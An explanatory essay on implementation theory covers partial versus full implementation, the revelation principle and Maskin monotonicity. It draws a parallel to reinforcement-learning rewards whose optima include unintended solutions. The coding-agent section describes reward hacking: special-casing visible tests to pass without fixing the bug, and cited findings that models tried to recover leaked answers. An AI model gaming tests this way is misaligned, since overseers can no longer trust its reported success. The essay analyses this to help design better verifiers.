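# Full versus partial implementation, and rewards whose optima include unintended solutions

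## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Implementation theory is the branch of economics that studies how to write the rules of a game so that people following their own interests bring about the result the rule-writer intended. Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by having a program score what they do and making high-scoring behaviour more common. The same rules may lead to a good result or a bad one, and a scoring program may give full marks both to the intended solution and to one that games the score. In both subjects, one can ask whether some of the best responses are good or whether all of them are.

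The economic version of the question grew out of the work of Leonid Hurwicz, who gave a general definition of a procedure for making social decisions in 1960 and in 1972 introduced the idea that such a procedure has to give people an incentive to be honest. In 1977 Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when every stable result of a procedure can be a good one, according to *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, the popular account of the economics prize that Hurwicz, Maskin and Roger Myerson shared in 2007. The AI version is much newer and became pressing when developers began training language models to write code against automatic tests and treating a pass as proof that the program was correct, a practice that Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, traces to papers from 2024 and 2025.

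### A rule for two people

In an example from *Mechanism Design* (Maskin, 2007), an energy authority must choose one energy source for two consumers, Alice and Bob. Alice cares about convenience and Bob about safety. How they rank the options depends on whether they think mostly about the present (state 1) or the future (state 2).

| | Alice, best to worst | Bob, best to worst | The authority wants |
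|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil |
| State 2 | nuclear, gas, coal, oil | oil, gas, coal, nuclear | gas |

A *state* is a full description of the facts that matter to the choice, usually the participants' preferences. Alice and Bob know the state, but the authority doesn't. The last column of the table is a *social choice rule*, a map from each state to the outcomes the designer finds acceptable there. The authority wants each consumer to get a first or second choice, which leaves exactly one acceptable outcome per state. Other rules accept many outcomes per state. *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, by Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, mentions the Pareto rule, which accepts every feasible outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

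If the authority knew the state, it could order oil or gas accordingly. Since it does not, it needs a *mechanism*, a set of rules that fixes what each participant may do and what outcome follows from their combined choices. In the obvious mechanism, Alice and Bob each announce a state. The authority supplies oil if both say "state 1", gas if both say "state 2", and flips a coin between oil and gas if they disagree. A *strategy* is what a participant chooses to do under the rules, which here is just an announcement.

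As Maskin points out, the scheme fails. Alice prefers gas to oil in both states, so she does better by saying "state 2" whatever the truth is and whatever Bob says. Bob prefers oil to gas in both states, so he always says "state 1". They always disagree, so the coin flip decides, and the authority gets what it wanted half the time.

In a version of Maskin's story with one change, the authority supplies nothing when the announcements disagree, and Alice and Bob both rank a blackout below all four sources.

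| | Bob says "state 1" | Bob says "state 2" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice says "state 1" | oil | blackout |
| Alice says "state 2" | blackout | gas |

Suppose the true state is 1 and both tell the truth, so the outcome is oil. Alice would rather have gas, but if either she or Bob alone changes their announcement, the result is a blackout. Their pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no participant gains by deviating alone. It is also strict, because anyone who deviates alone ends up worse off.

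Under the changed rule, joint lying is also a strict Nash equilibrium, and it gives an outcome the authority did not want. Suppose that in state 1 both say "state 2". The outcome is gas, which is Alice's first choice and Bob's last among the four sources. Alice has no wish to switch, and if Bob alone switches to the truth, the lights go out, which he likes even less. (If the two may also randomise, there is a third equilibrium, with blackouts some of the time.) In state 2 the roles are reversed. Joint truth gives gas, while joint lying gives oil, Bob's favourite.

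People would sometimes reach the good equilibrium anyway. *Nash equilibrium and mechanism design* (Maskin 2011) gives a game in which both players get 9 in one equilibrium and 1 in the other, so the better one stands out. The good equilibrium doesn't stand out this way in the energy case, because in each state one of the two consumers is better off in the bad equilibrium.

### A coding agent and its tests

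Suppose a library has a function that should report whether a given year is a leap year, but it only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. It gets 1900 wrong, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that reads and edits code and runs commands on its own, receives the bug report and three tests it can read, which check the years 1900, 2000 and 2024.

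| Action | What the agent does | Three visible tests | Reward | Answer for 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | fixes the bug by adding the century rule | pass | 1 | right |
| S | special-cases the tests: returns "no" if the year is exactly 1900 | pass | 1 | wrong |
| N | does nothing | fail on 1900 | 0 | wrong |

The *reward function* is the rule that turns the agent's behaviour into a number, in this case 1 if all three tests pass and 0 if any fails. The tests are the *verifier*, the automatic check that decides whether an answer receives reward. S is an *accepted error* because it passes the verifier but fails the intended task.

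A *policy* is a rule saying what the agent does in each situation. The leap-year task has a single situation, so a policy comes down to three probabilities, f, s and n, that add up to one. The expected reward is

1·f + 1·s + 0·n = 1 − n.

An *optimum* is a policy that no other policy beats on expected reward. The highest possible expected reward is 1, and every policy with n = 0 reaches it. The optima therefore include always fixing the bug, always special-casing, and every random mixture of the two. Before writing any reward, the designer chooses a *set of acceptable policies*, the ones she would be content to see. If she accepts only "always F", exactly one of the infinitely many optima is acceptable.

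F and S earn the same reward, which is called a *tie*. If the designer also deducted a small amount for each added line, and S added fewer lines than F, then S would earn more than the real fix, F, which is a worse problem called a *misranking*.

*Reward hacking* means earning more reward in ways that do not serve, or that damage, the designer's intended goal. An agent that moves from N to S is reward hacking, because its reward rises from 0 to 1 while the function stays broken for 2100. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on long projects, uses a similar term for obtaining reward without accomplishing the intended task. It also guards against something very like S. Some of its tests are public, so an agent could write the expected outputs into its program, and agents are therefore also graded on altered versions of the tests that they have never seen.

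An accepted error need not look like cheating, though. An agent may make an honest mistake that thin tests fail to catch. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes ordinary false positives, which arise passively from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, the special case in which the agent actively exploits a leak or shortcut. This distinction doesn't affect which policies are optimal, because both kinds of program earn the reward.

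Special-casing is common in practice, if less reliable than the table suggests. The Qwen Team's automated review flagged "visible-test overfitting" in 30% of one model's attempts at its training tasks. Those attempts passed 51.6% of the time, against 60.0% for all attempts. So trying S is no guarantee of full marks, and the leap-year table describes the occasions on which it works. (The lower pass rate doesn't show that special-casing hurts, either. An agent may turn to it mostly on tasks it was going to fail.)

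### "Some" and "every"

O is the set of equilibrium outcomes of a mechanism in a given state, or the set of optimal policies under a reward function. G is the set of outcomes or policies the designer finds acceptable.

- Some optimum is good: there exists an x in O that belongs to G.
- Every optimum is good: O is not empty, and for all x in O, x belongs to G.

The two claims use different quantifiers, "there exists" and "for all". The clause about O being non-empty is needed because a statement about all members of an empty set is automatically true, so without it a mechanism with no equilibrium would count as perfect. Economists define partial and full implementation by requiring these two claims, respectively, to hold in every state. *The Theory of Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (Serrano, 2003) notes "weak" as another name for partial implementation, but other authors reserve that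 word for something stronger.

Under the blackout rule in state 1, O contains oil and gas (leaving randomised announcements aside) and G contains only oil, so the claim with "some" is true and the claim with "every" is false. The same holds in the leap-year task, where O contains every policy that always does something and G contains only "always F". Under the coin-flip rule, even the claim with "some" is false, because Alice and Bob disagree in both states in the only equilibrium.

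Maskin's solution to the energy problem shows that the stronger claim can be true. He drops the announcements. Alice picks Top or Bottom, Bob picks Left or Right, and this table gives the outcome.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

In state 1, Left is better for Bob whatever Alice does, because he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Given Left, Alice prefers oil to nuclear, so she picks Top and the outcome is oil. In state 2, Bottom is better for Alice whatever Bob does, because she prefers nuclear to oil and gas to coal. Given Bottom, Bob prefers gas to nuclear, so he picks Right and the outcome is gas. Each state has a single equilibrium, and it is the one the authority wants. The people, the states and the goal are the same as under the blackout scheme, so that scheme failed because of its design.

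The coding task can't be fixed as quickly. Adding 2100 to the visible tests stops S as written from getting the reward, but a version of S that special-cases both 1900 and 2100 would still get it.

### What the usual check establishes

A careful designer will usually check whether the behaviour she intends is optimal, but this does not rule out other optimal behaviour. In economics, the corresponding condition is *incentive compatibility*, which means that telling the truth is an equilibrium. *Implementation Theory* (Maskin and Sjostrom, 2002) is explicit that truth-telling need not be the only equilibrium. It describes a planner who asks three or more people to report the state and ignores a single dissenter. Truth-telling is an equilibrium because no one person can change the outcome by deviating, but any unanimous lie is an equilibrium for the same reason. The mechanism is therefore incentive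 compatible but gives the planner almost no protection against false reports.

A counterpart in AI training is how the Qwen Team validate each automatic verifier for tasks drawn from real software projects. The verifier must fail on the buggy code and pass once they apply the genuine fix. In the terms of the leap-year task, they confirm that N earns 0 and F earns 1, but they do not check what S earns. They acknowledge that this procedure does not guarantee that the tests match the task, so they add a separate quality filter.

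Because the reward can't exceed 1, a single run in which F earns 1 proves that F is optimal. The check therefore rules out every misranking, since no S can earn more than F, but it doesn't rule out any ties, because F is still optimal when some S earns the same reward.

The two claims also differ in how hard they are to prove. One good example proves "some". To prove "every", the designer has to know something about all the programs that would pass, and there are infinitely many, including ones nobody has thought of. She can't leave this to a general-purpose checker, because by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide for arbitrary programs whether they have a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as correctness. The Qwen Team cite this theorem in support of their own pessimism about verifiers. It is easier to look for a counterexample, since one accepted error refutes the claim. In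 an audit that Zhang cites, 25 to 28.5% of the coding tasks examined had at least one wrong solution that passed.

Watching what trained models do can't replace the proof, because it shows only which policy a particular model has learned. A model that always chooses F is compatible with a reward function that rewards S equally. On the leap-year task, expected reward is 1 everywhere on the line from "always F" to "always S", so it would not change if further training moved the model along that line. The observations are also mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) put frontier coding models in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every one tried to recover it anyway, mostly on the hardest problems. A month later, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely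 to cheat on complex tasks.

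## Partial and full implementation, and mechanisms with bad equilibria

Economists make the claims "some equilibrium is good" and "every equilibrium is good" precise by comparing the equilibrium outcomes O(θ) with the acceptable outcomes G(θ) in each state θ.

| | What must hold in every state θ |
|---|---|
| Partial implementation | O(θ) and G(θ) have at least one outcome in common |
| Weak implementation | O(θ) is not empty, and all of it lies inside G(θ) |
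| Full implementation | O(θ) = G(θ) |

Suppose the energy authority would accept either oil or gas in some state. If the equilibrium outcomes are oil and coal, the mechanism passes only the partial test in that state. If oil is the only equilibrium outcome, it passes the weak test but not the full one, because gas never arises. When a rule accepts a single outcome per state, weak and full implementation are the same.

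A mechanism that weakly implements a rule also fully implements a narrower rule that accepts only the mechanism's equilibrium outcomes. Maskin and Sjostrom therefore treat weak implementation as part of the theory of full implementation. A designer who only wants to avoid bad outcomes needs only weak implementation.

The names vary between authors. Maskin and Sjostrom use "weak" as in the table, whereas Serrano uses it to mean "partial". *Information About Other Players in Mechanism Design* (Yan 2024) uses "partial" more strictly, requiring every acceptable outcome to be an equilibrium outcome. Under that definition, a mechanism whose only equilibrium outcome is oil fails when gas is also acceptable. For rules with one acceptable outcome per state, the only difference that remains is whether "weak" excludes bad equilibria, which readers still have to check.

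### The revelation principle

Alice and Bob both knew the whole state, but in most applications each participant knows only her own part of it, called her *type* (for example, what a painting is worth to her), and assigns probabilities to the others' types. The corresponding equilibrium concept is the *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which every type of every participant maximises her expected payoff given the others' strategies.

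A *direct mechanism* asks each participant to report her type and picks an outcome from the reports. According to the revelation principle, if an equilibrium of any mechanism produces certain outcomes, some direct mechanism produces the same outcomes in an equilibrium where everyone reports honestly. Allan Gibbard first stated the principle in 1973 for dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. Economists soon extended it to Bayesian equilibria.

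The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium σ of it, in which participant i sends the message σᵢ(t) when her type is t. Let f be the map from everyone's types to the outcome that σ produces. The direct mechanism collects reported types and delivers the outcome f assigns to them.

Suppose everyone else is honest, and participant i, whose type is t, considers reporting r instead. She would get the outcome she could have had in the original mechanism by sending σᵢ(r) while the others followed σ. Since σ is an equilibrium, sending σᵢ(r) would not have raised her expected payoff there, so the false report doesn't raise it either. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium with the same outcomes as σ.

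The argument uses only the equilibrium σ. Every step also assumes that the others are honest, so it doesn't show what participant i would want to do if the others lied. The direct mechanism can have a bad equilibrium that the original lacked, because the translation drops every message that nobody sends under σ, and some of those messages may have ruled it out.

A simplified version of an example from Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, shows this. Carol either prefers allocation X to allocation Y or is indifferent between them. The two cases are equally likely, and only Carol knows which one holds. Dan always prefers Y. The designer wants X if Carol prefers it and Y if she is indifferent.

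In the direct mechanism only Carol reports anything, and reporting honestly is an equilibrium. Always saying "I care" is also an equilibrium, because Carol loses nothing by saying it when she doesn't mind. Dan then always gets X, even when Y would have pleased him without making Carol worse off. Palfrey and Srivastava fix this by also giving Dan a message, which swaps the two allocations.

| | Dan accepts | Dan swaps |
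|---|---|---|
| Carol says "I care" | X | Y |
| Carol says "I don't mind" | Y | X |

If Carol always says "I care", Dan now swaps and gets Y every time. A Carol who does care would then rather say "I don't mind", so the bad equilibrium is gone. Two equilibria remain. In one Carol is honest and Dan accepts, and in the other she says the opposite of the truth and he swaps. Both deliver what the designer wanted. (Palfrey and Srivastava leave out randomised strategies. With them there is a further equilibrium, in which Carol is honest, Dan tosses a coin, and the allocation is wrong half the time.)

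Applying the revelation principle to this improved mechanism and its honest equilibrium undoes the improvement. In that equilibrium Dan never swaps, so the direct version drops his message, and Carol can again say "I care" whether or not she does.

### An auction with a bad equilibrium

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to the first of two bidders and 6 to the second. If both bid their true values, the first bidder wins and pays 6. Bids of 0 and 12, respectively, are also a Nash equilibrium, in which the second bidder wins and pays nothing.

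| Bids | Bidder | Payoff | Payoff after changing the bid alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | first | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 with any bid above 6, 0 with any bid below 6 |
| 10 and 6 | second | 0 | 0 with any bid below 10, 6 − 10 = −4 with any bid above 10 |
| 0 and 12 | first | 0 | 0 with any bid below 12, 10 − 12 = −2 with any bid above 12 |
| 0 and 12 | second | 6 − 0 = 6 | 6 with any bid above 0 |

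If a coin settles ties, the expected payoff from a tie is the average of the payoffs from winning and losing, which is no improvement in any of the four rows. So neither bidder gains by deviating from either pair of bids. In the second equilibrium, the item goes to the person who values it less, and the seller's revenue falls from 6 to 0. This kind of equilibrium can exist even when the bidders don't know each other's values. If everyone knows only that no value exceeds 12, "always bid 0" and "always bid 12" are still best replies to each other.

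Both of these bids, though, are *weakly dominated*, meaning that some other strategy never does worse, whatever the other players do, and sometimes does better. For the first bidder, a bid of 10 does better than a bid of 0 when the rival bids between 0 and 10, since it wins at a profit, and does equally well when the rival bids more. For the second bidder, a bid of 12 does worse than a bid of 6 when the rival bids between 6 and 12, since it wins at a loss, and does equally well otherwise. The same comparison shows that every bid other than the bidder's true value is weakly dominated. If people avoid weakly dominated strategies, the auction has exactly one equilibrium, in which everyone bids their true value, so it fully implements the rule "give the item to whoever values it most".

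This assumption is also useful well beyond auctions. Palfrey and Srivastava prove that if nobody plays a weakly dominated strategy, any incentive-compatible rule can be the unique equilibrium outcome of some mechanism. The result requires at least three participants, nobody who is indifferent among all outcomes, and private values, meaning that what an outcome is worth to one person doesn't depend on what the others know. The mechanism usually needs more messages than a direct one, and the result holds far less generally when values are not private.

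It is less clear whether to assume that players avoid weakly dominated strategies. If the rival is certain to bid 12, the first bidder loses nothing by bidding 0, so he has little reason to change his bid. Maskin and Sjostrom cite work by Cabrales and Ponti in which players who adjust gradually can settle in the wrong equilibrium of a mechanism that relies on removing weakly dominated strategies.

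A small change to the auction makes the bad equilibrium much harder to dismiss. *Unique Implementation in Auctions and in Public Goods Problems*, by d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, gives an example with two bidders, who each value the item at 0 or 1 with equal probability. They can bid only 0 or 2/3, and the winner pays his own bid. In the good equilibrium, a bidder bids 2/3 if his value is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the seller's expected revenue is 1/2.

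In the bad equilibrium, both bidders always bid 0 and the seller earns nothing. A bidder with value 1 then has an even chance of getting the item free, which is worth 1/2 to him. If he raised his bid to 2/3, he would win for certain but gain only 1/3. Bidding 0 is the strict best reply, so it can't be weakly dominated. The bidders also prefer this equilibrium, since a bidder with value 1 expects only 1/4 in the good one.

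### Two agents whose pay is linked

Employment contracts can have the same fault. Suppose an employer has two sales managers in the same market, which is good half the time and bad the other half. A manager has high sales if they work and the market is good, and low sales otherwise. Working lowers a manager's payoff by 2, and the employer sees only the sales figures.

The employer pays each manager 10, or 0 if their sales are lower than the other manager's. If both work, their sales always match, so neither loses pay because of a bad market.

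| A manager's expected payoff | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Works | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Shirks | ½ · 10 + ½ · 0 = 5 | 10 |

Both managers working is an equilibrium, because 8 is more than 5. Both shirking is also an equilibrium, because 10 is more than 8. The managers are better off when both shirk, while the employer pays 20 for permanently low sales. Shirking is not weakly dominated, because it is strictly better than working when the other manager shirks.

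Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal incentive contracts with multiple agents*, studied a version with hidden information. An employer contracts with two agents, each of whom knows his own productivity and has partial information about the other's. The optimal incentive-compatible contracts have the equilibrium the employer intends, but they also have another that both agents prefer and that leaves the employer strictly worse off. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, calls this problem common. When agents are risk-averse, the cheapest contract that makes good behaviour an equilibrium typically creates other equilibria too, and the agents may find it appealing to collude on one of them without discussing it.

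Demski and Sappington proposed strengthening one agent's incentives until honesty is a dominant strategy for him. For the other agent, honesty then only has to be the best reply to honesty. In the sales example, the employer could promise the first manager 15 when his sales are higher than his colleague's. Against a shirker he now expects ½ · 15 + ½ · 10 − 2 = 10.5 from working and 10 from shirking, so he works whatever his colleague does. The second manager then expects 8 from working and 5 from shirking, so he works too.

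The extra promise costs nothing in this example, because two managers who both work always have equal sales. More realistically, each manager would also have luck of his own, and the employer would sometimes pay the 15 to a manager who was merely lucky. Risk-averse agents want compensation for uncertain pay, and the remedy costs the employer money in Demski and Sappington's model. Glover finds a similar pattern when the employer can audit effort and makes working the dominant strategy for both agents. Each agent's pay is then highest when the audits indicate that he worked and his colleague shirked, even though the audit of his colleague contains no information about his own effort.

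### Adding messages that expose a bad equilibrium

Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, later looked for a remedy that costs the employer nothing. They took Demski and Sappington's problem and gave one agent extra output options. By choosing one of them, he signals how far the other agent is cheating. They set the payments so that the only Bayesian equilibrium is the one the employer wanted.

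D'Aspremont and his co-authors use the same idea in their auction. Each bidder may raise a "flag", which earns the bidder 10 from the seller if the other bid turns out to be 0 but requires the bidder to pay the seller 12 if it turns out to be 2/3. In the good equilibrium the other bid is equally likely to be either, so raising the flag loses 1 on average and nobody does it. In the bad equilibrium the other bid is always 0, so raising the flag earns 10 for certain, and the bad equilibrium is no longer an equilibrium. The seller pays out nothing as long as the bidders play the good equilibrium.

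Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1990) turned the device into a general procedure. The designer starts with an incentive-compatible direct mechanism, then adds messages that eliminate the undesired equilibria one by one. They prove that if any mechanism fully implements a rule, a direct mechanism with added messages does too. They call this the *augmented revelation principle*. The ordinary revelation principle lets a designer consider only honest reports, and the augmented version adds the messages needed for full implementation. They also use it to derive conditions that any implementable rule must meet, and these conditions are sufficient in a large class of environments.

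The weakness of this literature is that its mechanisms often remove bad equilibria in theory without predicting what real people would do. Glover describes mechanisms with infinitely many messages for agents who have only two possible types. Many of them are "tail-chasing" schemes. In the simplest kind, participants who disagree each name a whole number and the highest number wins. Whatever the others name, a participant does better by naming a higher number, so no one has a best reply and that part of the game has no equilibrium.

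Simpler mechanisms exist if at least one participant slightly prefers telling the truth when a lie would gain nothing, as Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) assume in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*. Applied to the energy problem, their mechanism would choose the source from Alice's announcement alone and fine her if Bob's differs. Bob's announcement affects neither the source nor his own money, so a slight preference for honesty is enough to make him truthful whatever Alice does.

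If the state is 1 and having gas instead of oil is worth 100 to Alice, a fine of 150 makes honesty best for her too. Without Bob's taste for honesty the scheme fails, because he would be indifferent and both of them saying "state 2" would again be an equilibrium. The designer must also be able to levy large fines and know roughly how much is at stake.

### Why most applied work stops at partial implementation

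Most applied mechanism design ignores all this machinery. It finds the best incentive-compatible rule and assumes that people will be honest. The main attraction is that this problem can be solved. The revelation principle lets a designer choose a map from types to outcomes instead of searching through every conceivable set of rules. Her choice is subject to inequalities requiring that no type gains by imitating another. For two participants with two types each, there are four of these inequalities. Palfrey and Srivastava, who criticize stopping at incentive compatibility, call this simplification a major technical breakthrough.

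The answer is still of some use if one cares about every equilibrium, because incentive compatibility is also necessary for full implementation. No mechanism can therefore guarantee more than the best incentive-compatible rule achieves.

The other defence is that the honest equilibrium stands out. Serrano points out that telling the truth is a natural focal point in such mechanisms, which makes the equilibrium easy to learn, and he cites supporting laboratory evidence. Participants can coordinate on the truth without having to guess which lie the others will tell.

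Implementation theorists reply that people may well look for something better than the obvious equilibrium. The salience argument is fairly convincing in the second-price auction, because the first bidder gets 4 from honesty and nothing from the bad equilibrium, so he has no reason to go along with it. The argument is much weaker for the sales managers and for the bidders in the first-price auction, because they are all better off in the bad equilibrium, and the higher pay is obvious to them even if honesty is too. Palfrey and Srivastava write that examples like Demski and Sappington's "threaten the value of this whole approach to mechanism design".

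The theorists also have a practical point. A player in an ordinary game has to take the rules as they are and guess which equilibrium will arise, whereas a designer can change the rules. Adding a flag to the first-price auction leaves the honest equilibrium in place, as salient as before, and removes its rival. So where the repair is as cheap as a flag, it is hard to see why a designer would rely on salience. Where it takes an infinite message space, relying on salience is easier to defend. (Some rules have no repair at all in Nash equilibrium, and the condition that separates them from the rest is Maskin monotonicity.)

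### Telling the players about one another

A designer can also remove a bad equilibrium by changing what the players know instead of changing the messages. Yan's 2024 Harvard thesis, written with Maskin's advice, studies this approach using noisy signals about other players' types, which shift probabilities but never rule a type out.

For partial implementation such signals are no help. If honesty is a player's best reply after every signal she might receive, it is also her best reply on average over the signals, which is to say before receiving any. So any rule that is incentive compatible with the signals was already incentive compatible without them. (Perfect information is different. Yan gives a rule that is not even partially implementable when players know only their own types and becomes fully implementable when everyone knows everything.)

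Signals can matter for full implementation. In Yan's main example, players 1 and 2 are each "low" or "high", and their types are twice as likely to differ as to match. The designer wants outcome *a* if both are low, *d* if both are high, *e* if player 1 is high and player 2 is low, and *b* or *c*, depending on player 3's type, if player 1 is low and player 2 is high. Honest reporting is an equilibrium. But if player 1 reports the opposite of his type, a low player 2 expects 10/3 from doing the same and 8/3 from reporting honestly, and it is also an equilibrium for both to reverse their reports.

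Adding messages can't remove the reversal equilibrium, because any reason a player has to raise a flag under reversal also exists under honesty. Player 3, in particular, assigns each pair of reports the same probability in both cases.

Yan then gives player 3 a signal about player 2's type that is right two times in three. Suppose it indicates "low". Player 3 now thinks "both low" is twice as likely as "both high". The designer offers him the option to exchange outcomes *a* and *d*, and he likes *a* best. If he is the type that prefers *b* to *c*, his expected payoffs are as follows.

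| | Keeps the rule | Exchanges *a* and *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 are honest | 32/9 | 29/9 |
| Players 1 and 2 both reverse | 31/9 | 34/9 |

He takes the exchange only when the others are lying, so taking it reveals the lie and joint reversal is no longer an equilibrium. If the signal indicates "high", exchanging *b* and *e* has the same effect.

The argument treats the two signal values separately, as if the designer knew which one player 3 had received. This matters because, with the wrong offer, a player 3 whose signal indicated "high" would gain from exchanging *a* and *d* even when everyone else was honest, getting 34/9 instead of 31/9. Yan also doesn't specify where the signal comes from. A designer using this method would need a source of information about player 2 that player 3 can see, and a way to know what player 3 had learned from it.

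## Maskin monotonicity: when every equilibrium can be made good

A flag or a swap option removes a bad equilibrium only if somebody wants to use it when the others are lying and nobody wants to use it when the others are honest. For some social choice rules no such option exists, so no mechanism fully implements them in Nash equilibrium. In the 1970s Maskin found the property that these rules lack. In his setting all the participants know the state, as Alice and Bob did, and only the designer does not.

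### Outcomes that fall in nobody's ranking

Participant i's *lower contour set* at outcome a in state θ, written Lᵢ(a, θ), contains every outcome that i likes no better than a in that state, including a itself. In state 1 Alice ranks gas first, then oil, coal and nuclear, so her lower contour set at oil is {oil, coal, nuclear}. In state 2 she ranks oil last, so the set is only {oil}.

An outcome falls in a participant's ranking when another outcome that was no better than it becomes better. So if a does not fall for participant i between states θ and θ′, everything in Lᵢ(a, θ) is still in Lᵢ(a, θ′). As before, G(θ) is the set of acceptable outcomes in state θ. *Maskin monotonicity* requires the following.

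If a ∈ G(θ), and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′) for every participant i, then a ∈ G(θ′).

The energy authority's rule satisfies Maskin monotonicity. It selects oil only in state 1, and oil falls below coal and nuclear in Alice's ranking when the state changes from 1 to 2. It selects gas only in state 2, and gas falls in Bob's ranking when the state changes from 2 to 1.

Maskin proved that every rule that can be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium is monotonic. Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof. Suppose a mechanism fully implements the rule and a is acceptable in θ. Then some strategy profile m is a Nash equilibrium in θ and leads to a. Let Aᵢ be the set of outcomes that participant i can reach by changing only her own strategy in m. Because m is an equilibrium in θ, nothing in Aᵢ is better for her than a, so Aᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ).

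Now suppose the state changes to θ′ and outcome a falls in nobody's ranking. Then Aᵢ ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(a, θ′), so nobody gains by deviating in θ′ either. The profile m is therefore still an equilibrium, and it leads to a. Full implementation requires every equilibrium outcome to be acceptable, so a must belong to G(θ′).

Aᵢ is the same in both states because the designer doesn't know the state and so cannot make the outcome of each strategy depend on it. Only the participants' preferences differ, and if none of them would now gain by deviating, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium.

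A designer who needs only weak implementation can drop some acceptable outcomes from the rule until what remains is monotonic, provided that at least one outcome is left in every state.

### The condition as a preference reversal

It is often easier to use the condition the other way round. For a rule f that picks one outcome per state, monotonicity means that whenever f(θ) and f(θ′) differ, there is a participant i and an outcome x such that

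- in state θ, i likes x no better than f(θ), and
- in state θ′, i strictly prefers x to f(θ).

Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima*, call participant i a "whistle-blower" and x a "test allocation". Suppose the true state is θ′ but everyone behaves as if it were θ, so the outcome would be f(θ). To prevent this, the designer has to offer someone an outcome they prefer to f(θ). The same offer will also be open when the true state is θ, and then nobody must want to accept it. The outcome x satisfies both requirements.

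In Maskin's mechanism for the energy problem, Alice and Bob reach oil in state 1 by playing Top and Left. If they did the same in state 2, Alice could switch to Bottom and get nuclear power, which she ranks below oil in state 1 and above it in state 2. Nuclear power is the test outcome. The blackout scheme offered a lone dissenter no such outcome. (The counterpart in reward design is a test on which the intended and the unintended solution earn different rewards.)

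### Solomon's dilemma

In the biblical story, two women, here called Anne and Bets, each claim to be the mother of the same baby, and King Solomon has to decide between them. He can give the baby to Anne (a), give it to Bets (b) or have it cut in two (c). Each woman's first choice is to get the baby herself. The real mother would rather see the other woman have it than see it cut, while the impostor would rather see it cut than see the real mother have it.

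| | Anne, best to worst | Bets, best to worst | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1: Anne is the mother | a, b, c | b, c, a | a |
| State 2: Bets is the mother | a, c, b | b, a, c | b |

Outcome a is right in state 1. To see whether it falls when the state changes, compare the lower contour sets at a.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} |
| Bets | {a} | {a, c} |

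Each set in the state 1 column is contained in the set beside it in the state 2 column. Outcome a therefore doesn't fall in either woman's ranking from state 1 to state 2, so monotonicity requires it to be acceptable in state 2 as well. It isn't, because Bets is the mother in that state. Solomon's rule is not monotonic, so no mechanism with these three outcomes fully implements it in Nash equilibrium.

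Suppose Solomon had found a mechanism with an equilibrium that gives Anne the baby (outcome a) in state 1. Bets, the impostor, ranks a last, so she would switch to any strategy that led to b or c. Every strategy she has must therefore lead to a when Anne plays her equilibrium strategy. If Anne plays the same strategy in state 2, when she is the impostor, Bets is the real mother and cannot change the result.

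The women's preferences do change between the states, but not in a way that Solomon can use. Anne changes her mind about b and c, and neither of these is the outcome in question. Bets changes her mind about a and c, but a rises in her ranking. To expose the lie, he needs someone for whom a gets worse. (In the story, Solomon orders the baby cut and the impostor gives herself away by agreeing. An impostor who foresaw this would have begged for the baby's life as well.)

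Maskin makes the same point with a variation on the energy problem in which the two states differ only in how Alice orders her two lowest choices, coal and nuclear. If the authority wants oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2, its rule is not monotonic, because both consumers rank oil as high in state 2 as in state 1.

### How demanding the condition is

Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, point out that monotonicity is restrictive when a rule decides who pays for a project as well as whether to build it. For the building decision alone, the condition seems reasonable, since a town that should build a bridge should still build it when the bridge becomes more attractive to everyone. But suppose that each household values the bridge at 1, the bridge costs less than 1 in total, and the town builds it and divides the cost. Then one household's valuation rises to 100.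 The old outcome, including the division of the cost, has not fallen in any household's ranking, so a monotonic rule must keep it. The town therefore cannot charge households more because they value the bridge more.

Ordinary voting fails as well. Suppose that seven voters choose among x, y and z, and the option with the most first places wins.

| | Three voters | Two voters | Two voters | Winner |
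|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x, y, z | y, x, z | z, y, x | x |
| After | x, y, z | y, x, z | y, z, x | y |

The last two voters have moved y above z, and x was at the bottom of their ranking before and after. So x has not fallen in anyone's ranking, yet it now loses. With three or more options, this rule cannot even be weakly implemented in Nash equilibrium. Neither can the Borda rule, which awards points by rank. More generally, suppose every strict ranking of a finite set of options is possible. Then any fully implementable rule that picks one winner, and under which at least three options can win, must always follow the wishes of a single participant, a dictator.

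The result depends on the rule picking a single outcome. Rules that can accept several outcomes can be monotonic whatever the preferences. One such rule rejects an outcome exactly when some other outcome is strictly better for everyone. Another accepts every outcome that nobody likes less than a fixed status quo.

The negative results are stronger with two participants. Suppose every strict ranking is possible, and a rule never picks an outcome when both participants prefer some other. If the rule is implementable, it must be dictatorial, even if it accepts several outcomes per state. *Compromise by "multimatum"*, a 2026 paper on two-person bargaining, cites a related finding by Hannu Vartiainen that no efficient and symmetric bargaining solution can be Nash implemented.

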